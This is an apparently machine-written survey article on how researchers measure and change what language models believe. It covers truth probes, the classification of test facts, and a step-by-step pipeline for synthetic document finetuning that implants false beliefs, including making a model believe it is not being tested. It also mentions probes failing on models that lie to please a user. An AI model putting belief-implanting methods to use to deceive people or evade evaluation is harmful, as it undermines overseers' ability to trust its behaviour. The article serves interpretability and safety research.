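# Sorting Test Facts by Truth and Presence in the Training Data When Measuring What Language Models Believe

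## How researchers measure and change what a language model believes

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about the world. Researchers often want to know whether a model treats a given claim as true, and some also want to change whether it does. For example, a developer might replace a model's knowledge of how to make a poison with harmless errors, or lead a model to believe that nobody is testing it and then watch how it behaves. Researchers measure and change beliefs using statements called test facts.

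Test facts look more alike than they are. Suppose a researcher puts these five to a model whose training text stops before 2025:

- Gravity weakens with the cube of distance.
- President Trump has announced a 500 billion dollar AI infrastructure project called Stargate.
- The asteroid 2309 Mr. Spock takes its name from a cat.
- Hogwarts has four houses.
- The top drawer of this desk holds eleven paper clips.

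The gravity statement is a contradicted falsehood, a false statement whose true alternative, here the inverse square law, appears throughout the training text. If a model agrees with it, either the model is poor or someone has succeeded in changing it. Stargate is a post-cutoff fact. The training text contains nothing about it, so a "no" or an "I don't know" reflects only the training cutoff, the date at which that text ends. The asteroid is a rare fact, true but seldom written down, so an uncertain answer means that the model was trained on the fact but retained too little. Hogwarts is known fiction. "Yes" is correct about the novels and "there is no such school" is correct about Britain, so a wrong answer may only reflect a different reading of the question. The paper clip statement is an unrecorded fact, if we assume that someone has just counted the clips and the number is right. The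 best answer a model can give is that it cannot know, and confident agreement would be a lucky guess. Because wrong answers mean different things in these five cases, a score that averages accuracy across them does not measure any one thing.

### What counts as belief

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025), whose test set supplied the gravity and Stargate examples, counts a model as believing a claim when its behaviour fits the claim across a wide range of contexts. A model that repeats a claim when asked about it but ignores it when a task depends on it does not qualify. The paper calls its definition loose and leaves open whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, that a model believes a fact if it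 behaves as if it does.

A model can act as if a claim were true because it was prompted or trained to pretend, so behaviour alone doesn't show what it believes. For that reason, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) adds a second test, which uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sentence. The test checks whether the activations for the claim resemble those for sentences the model already treats as true.

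In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a system built to predict the next word could still have beliefs. They say critics who rule this out confuse what a system was trained for with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans sometimes track the truth as a by-product. Whether a model does something similar is an empirical question, and they propose four standards for answering it, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

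Accuracy requires that the beliefs a researcher decodes from the model be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Coherence requires these beliefs to be consistent, so rewording a sentence should not change the result, and belief in a claim should go with disbelief in its negation. Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces text, which a researcher can test by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes to match.

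Accuracy causes the most trouble when choosing test facts. Researchers can only score statements whose answers are settled, and the true ones tend to share other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A method can learn to detect one of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein found an example in Azaria and Mitchell's earlier classifier, which was trained on statements such as "Penguins can fly" but none containing "not". On a set of common facts, the classifier's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences, even after they trained it on some negated sentences. They also suggest including claims that no model could reasonably hold a firm belief about, such as whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, to check whether the decoded confidence stays suitably low.

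### Three ways to elicit a belief

The simplest way to measure what a model believes is to ask it questions. Wang and colleagues use four question formats, which many later studies borrow. One is a four-option multiple-choice question about the claim. In another, the model chooses between the true and false versions. In a third, the model answers an open-ended question, and a second model judges which version the answer fits. In the strictest format, Generative Distinguish, the model reads full descriptions of both versions and reasons about which is more likely. The formats can give different results for the same model. After Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing an inverse cube law of gravity, it used that law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the inverse square law when it saw the two side by side.

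A researcher can also ask the model to state a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with a belief inferred from many of the model's responses. For the best models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, but for weak models it recovered much less. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a way to detect when a stated probability does not reflect what drives the model's choices. For example, a model might state a 70% chance of disease for each of a hundred patients but recommend treatment for only half of them. If those patients turn out to be sicker than the rest, the model's choices drew on information that the stated 70% left out, so 70% was not the belief it acted on.

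The timing of a question also affects what the answer shows. In one experiment, a model is supposed to pick a secret word for a guessing game, and the researchers later ask what the word was. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that the reply shows which word the model favours when asked, but not that it had settled on any word earlier. The same caution applies when researchers ask about a fact after a long conversation on the subject.

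Comparing the probabilities of rival answers avoids some of this, because the model doesn't have to write a reply. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it gives 0.06 to the option stating a false claim and 0.54 to the option stating the true version, the false claim's share is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54), or 0.10. Slocum and colleagues use this normalised probability, measured before any editing, to estimate the model's prior belief, or how plausible each false claim already was to it. Sutradhar and Roger use a similar comparison for entities, in a test taken from Nutter and colleagues. They have the model continue a sentence asking whether something is real or fictional, compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", and average over three wordings and three system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation).

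The comparison has to be between answers, because the probability of the statement itself is a bad substitute. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) shows this with simple sentences about cities. For statements placing a city in a country, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text correlated with its truth at 0.85. With "not" in each sentence, the correlation was −0.63. The most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France, which makes the sentence false.

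### How a truth probe works

The remaining method reads the model's activations directly. A truth probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations to separate true statements from false ones. The version that Marks and Tegmark favour needs almost no machinery. They feed the model many statements whose truth they know and record, for each, the list of numbers that one layer produces at the end of the sentence. They average the lists for the true statements and the lists for the false ones, and subtract:

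θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average for true statements, μ⁻ the average for false ones, and θ the direction that leads from false to true. To score a new statement with activation x, they subtract the overall average m, multiply by θ entry by entry, add up the products and squash the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p(x) = σ(θ · (x − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. In this example, two true statements have activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two false ones have (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). The averages are (2, 1) for the true statements and (−1, −1) for the false ones. Their difference is θ = (3, 2), and the overall average is (0.5, 0). If a new statement has activation (1, 0.5), subtracting the overall average leaves (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of θ and adding the products gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5,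 and σ(2.5) is about 0.92, so the probe classifies the statement as true. For another statement at (0, 0.5), the sum is −1.5 + 1 = −0.5 and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so the probe classifies it as false. These scores depend on the length of θ, so 0.92 should not be read as 92% confidence.

A direction that separates true statements from false ones may track something that usually accompanies truth, such as how likely the text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained one set of probes on likely and unlikely text with no factual content. These probes did worse than chance where probable text tends to be false, as with the negated sentences, so the models carry information about truth beyond plausibility. The researchers also tested whether the direction affects what a model does, which is Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. They added the direction θ to the activations of false statements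 about Spanish vocabulary and measured how far the model moved towards labelling them true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model became as confident as it is about true statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85. A direction fitted to the same data by logistic regression, the more usual method for such a classifier, scored 0.33.

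That is good evidence for simple, settled statements, but Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the related worry that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood when the statements are plausible falsehoods. The paper also found that a probe trained on plain text still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% in Qwen 3 8B. It is unclear, though, what a truth probe's score means for a test fact that is neither settled nor widely recorded, and much of the evidence on fiction and recent events depends on the answer.

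### Three ways to change a belief

Knowledge editing is any method that changes what a model says or believes about a chosen fact. The simplest is to state the fact in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues tested this by having Claude write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as it could make them, and reported results for the most effective. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and the model can treat the statement as an instruction to play along. Sutradhar and Roger saw this in Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Their own method trains a single model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They hope the model will then treat any new fact in the tag as something it already knew.

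A researcher can instead edit the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, which takes a claim as a subject, an old object and a new object, such as "France's capital", "Paris" and "Rome". The method treats part of the network as a lookup table in which the model's representation of the subject is the key and its representation of the object is the value. It changes the weights so that the old key returns the new value. This suits one-line facts. To implant a longer story, the researchers had to split it into dozens of such lines, and they struggled to give each line enough detail for the model to connect it to the others without making it so wordy that the edit attached to the wrong words.

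Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) teaches a model a claim the way the model first learned facts, through training on text. Researchers have a language model write thousands of documents that all assume the claim is true, then train the target model on them. The steps below follow the pipeline of Wang and colleagues, with additions by Slocum and colleagues.

1. **Universe context.** The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim holds, with background, supporting reasoning and consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, the description can settle whether the year is still the same length. A language model condenses it into a list of key facts. Wang and colleagues pair it with a description of the true state of affairs, and generate their test questions from the pair.
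2. **Document types.** For each key fact, the model lists kinds of document that might naturally mention it, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. **Document ideas.** The model expands each type into specific plans. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives a sense of the numbers: 11 key facts, 75 document types for each and 40 ideas for each type, which multiplies out to 33,000 ideas.
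4. **Documents.** The model writes one or more documents for each idea. Those of Slocum and colleagues average about 500 tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
5. **Revision.** The model criticises and rewrites each document to remove leftover placeholders and anything that contradicts the universe context.
6. **Mixing with web text.** Slocum and colleagues add one ordinary web page for every synthetic document. They also put a short fixed tag in front of each synthetic document and leave the tag out of the training target, so that the model learns the content without learning to produce it unprompted. Without these two steps the finetuned model tends to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions.
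7. **Finetuning.** The target model trains on the mixture as though it were more pretraining text, usually for a single pass. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each fact, and adjusted a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole network. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) follows the same recipe with about 56,000 documents.

Wang and colleagues first reported that revision made a drastic difference. Two months later they found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, which made those drafts unusually inconsistent. With the bug fixed, revision helps only modestly. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that whether documents agree with the universe context and plainly restate the claim matters much more than whether they look realistic. They also found that generating the same number of documents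 from more distinct prompts hardly changed scores on direct questions about the fact, but greatly raised scores on questions about its indirect consequences. A study that asks only direct questions would therefore miss the benefit of varied prompts.

### Belief depth

Researchers cannot assume that SDF has worked. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that checking whether a model holds an implanted belief is essentially the same problem as checking what an unedited model believes, since either model could be role-playing. Slocum and colleagues address this with a graded, three-part measure called belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training.

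Researchers test generality by checking whether the model uses the claim where it is relevant. One implanted falsehood is that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In the downstream task, the model writes software for a smart oven, and the researchers check which temperature it uses. A question about causal implications might concern safety rules in a commercial bakery, without mentioning the baking temperature. For the Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from first principles, the model estimates a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model grades whether each answer fits the false version or the true one, and the researchers drop answers that it grades as ambiguous.

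Robustness tests check whether an implanted belief holds up under pressure. The researchers tell the model that it has just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also give it a passage containing the implanted claim and ask what is wrong with the passage, and they have a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. In a separate experiment, they make a reasoning model think for longer before it answers. These tests matter because a model can pass the easier ones by pretending. When Slocum and colleagues instructed a model to pretend that a false claim was true, it scored well on open-ended questions and on choosing between the true and false versions of the claim. Its score fell once they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning.

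To test internal representations, Slocum and colleagues first train a standard truth probe on general knowledge and apply it to pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the truth. The implant counts as successful when the probe classifies the false statement as true and the true one as false. In a stricter test, the adversarial probe, they implant 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, add 20 facts that they leave alone, and train a probe on 59 of the 60 topics to see whether it classifies the last one correctly. If no such probe can pick out an implanted falsehood, the model represents it much as it represents the truth. If a probe can, the result is harder to interpret, as they acknowledge, because the probe may be detecting some quirk of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger also use the Jacobian lens, which translates activations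 from the middle of the network into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surface while the model is answering.

Any of these measures can lose its value if researchers train a model to score well on it. In one version of their method, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a model for acting on a false fact without naming the prompt as its source, which is almost exactly how they score belief. The scores rose, but the researchers warn that high scores may no longer reflect how deeply the model holds the belief.

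## Truth and presence in the training data as separate properties of a fact

Whether a statement is true is a separate question from whether it appears in a model's training text, though the two are correlated. Most of what people write about cities or chemistry is true, and most falsehoods that researchers make up for experiments don't appear in the training text. But many people have repeated the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the number of paper clips in a particular drawer is a fact that nobody has written down.

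Crossing the two properties gives four cells. In this first version, a statement is present if the training text asserts it, in any wording.

| | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| True | Well-known facts; rare facts; known fiction, judged within its story | True post-cutoff facts; unrecorded facts |
| False | Common misconceptions; known fiction, judged as a claim about the real world | Most contradicted falsehoods; false post-cutoff facts; invented facts |

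Invented facts fit only roughly, since a statement about a town that doesn't exist may be neither true nor false.

TruthfulQA is the best-known test set for statements that are false but present in the training data. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark paper, describes it as 817 questions, mostly based on false beliefs or common misconceptions. They test whether a model repeats falsehoods that it may have learned by imitating people. In the original 2022 study, larger models tended to be less truthful, possibly because models that imitate people better also learn more of their mistakes.

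The table is too coarse, as the cell for false and absent statements shows. This cell includes the inverse cube law of gravity, a claim about a town that an experimenter made up last week, and a false report of an election held after the training cutoff. None of these is stated as true in the training text, but many passages contradict the first, none mention the town in the second, and many discuss the candidates in the third.

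### Presence of the claim, the subject and a rival

Presence in the training data is more useful to record when researchers separate it into three kinds. The claim is present if the text asserts the statement. The subject is present if the text discusses the person, place or thing the statement is about. A rival claim is present if the text asserts something incompatible with the statement.

| Kind of test fact | Claim | Subject | Rival |
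|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted falsehood (inverse cube gravity) | Rare or absent | Common | Common |
| Common misconception (the Great Wall) | Common | Common | Common, as corrections |
| Post-cutoff fact about a famous person | Absent | Common | Present if the fact replaces an older one |
| Rare fact | Rare | Rare or common | Usually absent |
| Known fiction | Common | Common | Varies |
| Invented fact | Absent | Absent | Absent |
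| Unrecorded fact | Absent | Absent or common | Usually absent |

A common misconception also counts as a contradicted falsehood if the training text corrects it. But the training text includes both sides of the Great Wall question and essentially one side of the gravity question, so a study that pools the two kinds of falsehood mixes cases where the model starts with very different evidence.

The first table put invented facts and post-cutoff facts in the same cell, but they differ in how much related text the training data contains. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" is an invented fact from *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), and a model can judge it only by how the names look. For the Stargate announcement, a post-cutoff fact, the model has years of text about Donald Trump, AI companies and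 the cost of data centres, so it can judge how plausible the claim is, and it can be confidently wrong. If a country changes its prime minister after the cutoff, the old one's name appears many times in the training text, so the true statement about the new one looks to the model much like a falsehood that the text contradicts.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues compared known fiction with invented statements in one experiment across 21 models. Asking a model to treat invented statements as true generally upset more of its correct beliefs than asking it to treat fictional ones as true. But the two kinds of statement differ in whether the training text contains the subject as well as whether it contains the claim. It contains both for "Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" and neither for the Norminsk statement. The fictional set also includes statements that are wrong about their own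 story. Comparing these with the correct ones would vary the claim while keeping the subject familiar.

Rivals are worth recording because two claims can look equally strong on their own but face different competition. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. They measure this fragility by supposing, in turn, every other statement that the model doesn't reject, and recording how often the belief stays above a threshold. They then matched beliefs on their individual probability and challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 83.3% of the combinations of model and topic. The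 measure covers all unrejected statements, most of which are not rivals, and it is based on the model's beliefs instead of the corpus. The result supports the idea that a belief's stability depends on what else the model finds plausible, but it doesn't show that rival claims in the training text cause the fragility.

### A date and a world for every truth label

Truth labels also need more detail than "true" or "false". Some statements, such as one about who is prime minister, become true or false as the world changes. *HalluLens* warns that some reference answers in TruthfulQA are wrong or outdated, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

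Other statements stay true or false while opinion about them changes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* sorts statements by whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have accepted them. "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false today and was false in 1882, when Charles Darwin would probably have believed it. A record for a test fact should therefore list the date at which the statement holds separately from the period in which people believed it.

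Whether a statement is true depends on which world it describes, as well as on the date. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) label "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it is true in the novel. Dies, Maynard and colleagues label fictional statements as neither true nor false, even when they match the story, because they want to measure truth about the real world. That choice is easy to defend in medicine, one of their topics, because a fictional drug can't treat real patients. Both labels are reasonable, but a model that gives the same answer to the same sentence would pass one test and fail the other. Adding "in the novels" or "in the real world" to the sentence removes the difference.

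### Frequency mistaken for truth

The main danger in confusing truth with presence is that a test meant to measure belief may only measure how often an answer appears in the training data. A model trained to predict text gets no direct reward for truth. If 900 documents give one answer to a question and 100 give another, the best prediction gives the first answer a probability of 90%, whichever is right. On most test sets the true answer is also the common one, so a model that tracks frequency gets the same score as one that tracks truth.

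A model might still learn something about truth from prediction, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) builds a toy world to isolate one reason why. Each training example makes two statements in a row about different subjects, each of which has one correct attribute. Most examples give both attributes correctly, as a careful writer would, but a small share replace both at random, to represent a careless writer.

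Suppose eight writers in ten are accurate and the others pick each attribute at random from ten options. Before reading anything, a model should give the correct second attribute a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. This rises to about 0.98 if the first statement was true and drops to 0.1 if it was false, because only writers who pick at random make false statements. Working out whether the first statement is true therefore helps the model predict the second. Models trained in this toy world develop activations in which a straight line separates true statements from false ones, as in large models.

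In that world, though, the correct attribute is also by far the most common one. The model has learned to detect when a writer differs from the majority. So if most writers shared the same error, the model would treat that error as the truth.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) removes the difference in frequency by including every problem in its main training sets exactly twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one. A model that only copied frequencies would prefer the correct answer exactly half the time. The paper suggests that models can do better because correct answers follow a rule, which takes little capacity to store, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. If that's right, the advantage comes from regularity rather than truth, and it wouldn't help models reject a coherent false system whose errors follow a rule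 of their own.

The paper also identifies a flaw in a very common way of estimating prior belief, which is to compare one true option with one false one. Suppose half of the documents answer a question correctly and the other half are split evenly among five wrong answers. A model that copies these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each wrong one. Compared with any single wrong answer, the correct one gets a share of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, although only half the documents are right. Researchers who use this method will see a preference for truth that the spread of errors over several answers could produce on its own.

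#### The control for likely text

Marks and Tegmark addressed this worry in 2023 with a control that became the starting point for later work. They had LLaMA-13B generate 10,000 texts with no factual content, each up to 100 tokens long and ending in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely. Probes trained on these texts failed on negated sentences but did well on simple Spanish translations, where truth and probability correlate at 0.95. Truth probes trained on factual statements transferred much better.

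However, when Marks and Tegmark tried to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false Spanish statements as true, the direction for likely text scored 0.70, not far below the 0.85 of their best truth direction. They had no explanation for why a direction that classifies truth poorly should influence the model's answers so much.

The control rules out one simple explanation, that the probe responds to how expected the last word is. It can't rule out a slightly more complicated one, that the model tracks how often texts link Paris with France and reverses the result when a statement contains "not". Such a model would classify every city statement correctly, with or without negation, but would still be tracking what people commonly write.

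#### Later tests of whether truth directions generalise

Early layers do seem to work like the first half of that account. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layer 4 to layer 10 had an AUROC close to 0, so they ranked the statements almost exactly backwards. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

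They also measured how much of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that reverses with "not" and how much along one that doesn't. The shares were about 0.38 and 0.1 at layer 7 and about equal at layer 12, and after that the direction that doesn't reverse had the larger share. A truth probe from too early a layer may therefore measure how closely a city and a country go together. The truth of statements that need counting or arithmetic could only be read from later layers, and instructing the model to assess correctness also changed the direction, so a single probe setting won't suit every kind of test fact.

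A probe might also use wording as a shortcut. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reran Marks and Tegmark's tests with a classifier that used only short word sequences and nothing from the model. It scored close to chance on most of the sets. After training on city statements and their negations, it scored 0.50 on negated Spanish translations, where the published probes scored 0.96 and 0.99, so wording alone doesn't explain that transfer. Other test sets are more prone to shortcuts. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists earlier findings that answer length, cues in the question and accidental correlations in a dataset can mislead a probe, and describes transfer between datasets as still difficult.

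Misconceptions are especially easy to spoil in this way. A writer who wants a false statement containing "not" will often deny the myth by accident and produce a true one. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which tries to remove surface cues from truthfulness benchmarks, uses a model to write its statements and warns it about this mistake. For example, "No, the Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" can't serve as a false statement because it's true.

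Ying and colleagues ran the broadest test of transfer. They wrote true and false statements of four types, about 1,200 of each, whose truth depends on definitions, the world, logic or a story. They added a larger set about ethical behaviour from earlier work. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one of the five types generally worked well on the others. Because the experiment covers both real and fictional facts, it is direct evidence that the model represents them similarly.

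The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so true statements broke the instruction. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain truth directions of varying breadth, some that work everywhere and some that work for only one type. The narrow ones had more influence. Steering Llama-8B along them slightly improved its preference for correct answers to factual questions, on average, while steering along the general direction slightly worsened it.

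A probe that tracks frequency should also transfer from facts to fiction. Far more people have written that Frodo carried the ring to Mordor than that he carried it anywhere else, just as far more have written the correct boiling point of water than any wrong one. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* notes more generally that natural text confounds truth with frequency, style and topic. Testing a probe on more types of statement doesn't separate truth from frequency if the true statements are also the more frequent ones in every type.

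#### Tests in which truth and familiarity disagree

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a similar ambiguity, between a probe for the truth and a probe for the answer that a model has been told to give. It concluded that only cases where the candidate explanations predict different results can show which one is right. For truth and frequency, those cases are common misconceptions and surprising truths.

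Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, ran such a test on versions of OLMo 3 saved at different points in training. They showed the model labelled examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false). They then asked about true claims that sound false, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and about common misconceptions, which sound true. A model that had learned from the examples to label claims by whether they sound true would do badly.

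Performance swung back and forth during training, with the model sometimes following what is true and sometimes what sounds true. The same saved versions were stable on ordinary test sets, so general noise doesn't explain the swings. The result suggests that a model can hold both signals, and that which one guides its answers can depend on when training stopped. Testing a finished model once would not reveal this. OLMo's training data is public, but the study didn't count how often each claim appears in it, so "sounds true" is a judgement about the claims rather than a measured frequency.

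*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* offers a second case, using truth probes. It compares false statements that were standard beliefs in their day with others, on matched topics, that were already known to be false. Before any role-play, the two groups scored almost the same, whereas the first group should have scored higher if past popularity raised the score. A separate probe could tell the groups apart with 95.2% accuracy, using a direction almost unrelated to the truth direction (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). So the model represents which beliefs belong to an era separately from what the truth probe measures.

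That result is evidence against the simplest version of the frequency account, in which anything that many people once asserted looks true. But modern writers mostly mention the aether to explain that it doesn't exist, and the study didn't measure frequency. A model that tracks what recent, reliable text asserts would give the same result. To go further, researchers would need to count assertions and corrections in a known corpus and find misconceptions that still outnumber their corrections.

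### How researchers establish presence

#### Searching for exact text

When a model's training corpus is public, the simplest way to check whether a fact is present is to search the corpus. Infini-gram is a public tool that does this with a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in the index, so the tool can count them in milliseconds, even in trillions of tokens. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used Infini-gram to count sentences from novels in the training data of two model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, and documented the tool's errors.

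The count is a minimum because the search misses copies that differ from the query by a curly quotation mark or a line break. Sixty-two sentences from books that are certainly in the OLMo-2 corpus returned zero matches. A 140-word paragraph usually returns zero as well, so Nik Khah used sentences of 10 to 16 words. An index that is offline or has received a badly formed query also returns nothing, which looks the same as when the text is absent, so each batch of searches started with a phrase known to be in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged".

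Facts are harder to find in training data than sentences from novels, because people can word the same fact in many ways. Finding no matches for one wording is only weak evidence that the fact is absent. Researchers can also wrongly assume that something they made up is absent. Nik Khah changed one word in each of twelve famous lines, and two of the altered lines turned out to be variants that other people had written.

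*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that highlights the parts of a model's response that match its training data and shows the matching documents. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it covers about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from all three stages of training: the main pretraining, a shorter second stage on different data, and the final training as an assistant. By contrast, the index that Nik Khah used for OLMo-2 leaves out the second stage.

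#### Counting documents that link subject and answer

Searching for two names in the same passage partly avoids the problem of wording. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact, such as a city and its country, occurred in the same training sequence. For the first OLMo models, the researchers could rebuild the batches of text in training order and count these co-occurrences up to any point in training. For GPT-J, an older model, they could only count them over the whole corpus.

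Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, credit Kandpal and colleagues with showing a clear link between how often two entities occur together in the training data and how well a model associates them. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it.

But two names can appear together in text that doesn't assert the claim. "Great Wall" and "Moon" occur together both in pages that repeat the myth and in pages that correct it. A search for "gravity" near "inverse cube" would find correct explanations of tides, because tidal forces weaken with the cube of distance. The method also misses passages that use a pronoun or a nickname. Researchers can read a sample of the matches and sort them into assertions, denials and passages that do neither, which gives separate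 estimates for the claim and its rival.

#### Proxies for closed corpora

The makers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers have to estimate indirectly whether a fact appears in it. One common proxy is the popularity of the fact's subject, such as how many people visit its encyclopedia page. Popularity measures the subject, not the claim, so an obscure detail about a famous person would count as likely to be present. It can also mislead if the subject became famous after the training cutoff.

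It is risky to use counts from an open corpus in place of counts from a closed one. For 747 sentences, Nik Khah found a correlation of only 0.15 between the number of copies in the OLMo-2 corpus and the number in the Pythia corpus. A typical sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one and about ten times in the other. The corpora agreed mainly on the most famous lines. So a researcher can assume that a very well-known fact is in any large corpus, but can't assume that a rare fact's count in one corpus holds for another.

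Another proxy is the probability that the model gives to a text, though two studies seem to disagree about how well it works. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives a text lower probability, correlated strongly with counts of short word sequences in the training data. Nik Khah found that probability was almost useless for telling whether a whole sentence had appeared there. For ordinary sentences the AUROC was 0.60, and it didn't improve as the number of copies rose from one to a thousand. It reached 0.83 only for famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies, and the test included only twelve of them.

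To control for differences between sentences, Nik Khah also gave the same sentence to both model families and tested whether perplexity was lower for the family whose training data contained it more often. The correlation was about −0.08 for the 7-billion-parameter pair, which is in the expected direction but tiny. The two studies are consistent if perplexity indicates how ordinary the wording is but reveals very little about whether a particular statement was in the training text.

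In Nik Khah's one-word edits, the models preferred the original in over 90% of pairs, and by about the same margin whether it had appeared in the training data once or a hundred times. This is probably because the author's word fitted better. When researchers make a false statement by changing one word of a true one, a model may likewise prefer the true statement because its wording fits better, rather than because it is true.

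Familiar wording also affects truth probes. Haller and colleagues rewrote true and false statements with typos, in unusual word order or in another language, and trained new probes on each version. On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as the wording became less expected, even for questions that the model answered correctly. If the invented facts in a study have stranger wording than the well-known ones, the wording alone may make a probe worse at separating true from false.

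Researchers can check whether an invented fact is absent from the training data by asking a model about it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had GPT-4o write documents about made-up events, along with questions about them. GPT-4o then tried to answer each question with and without the document, and for their multiple-choice tests they kept only the questions it couldn't answer without the document. This removes questions with guessable answers, but it doesn't prove absence, since a model can also fail on a fact that appeared a few times in its training data. A check on GPT-4o is also weak evidence about what another model's corpus contains.

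#### Dating the cutoff

Each source in a training corpus has its own effective cutoff, the date after which it contributes little, and this can be well before the cutoff that the developer announces. A web crawl from one month includes pages that nobody has edited for years, and the developer may combine it with an older copy of an encyclopedia. Later training stages can add newer text.

With an open corpus, a researcher can look up when each source was collected and count mentions of dated events month by month. The counts fall off before the data actually ends, because people keep writing about an event for years and little has been written yet about the last few months. With a closed model, the researcher can take dated versions of the same pages and check which version the model predicts best. Nik Khah's results suggest that a single page would provide almost no information, so the researcher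 needs to average over many pages.

Neither approach gives an exact boundary, and text written before some events already contains facts about them, such as the candidates in an election or the host of a sports tournament. For a post-cutoff fact, it's therefore safer to choose an unexpected event that happened at least several months after the latest date in the data from any training stage.

### Six statements classified for one open model

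OLMo-2-32B-Instruct is a good model for a worked example because all of its training data can be searched. The table gives the label each statement should receive and the evidence that would confirm or overturn that label. The presence column lists the claim, the subject and the rival, in that order.

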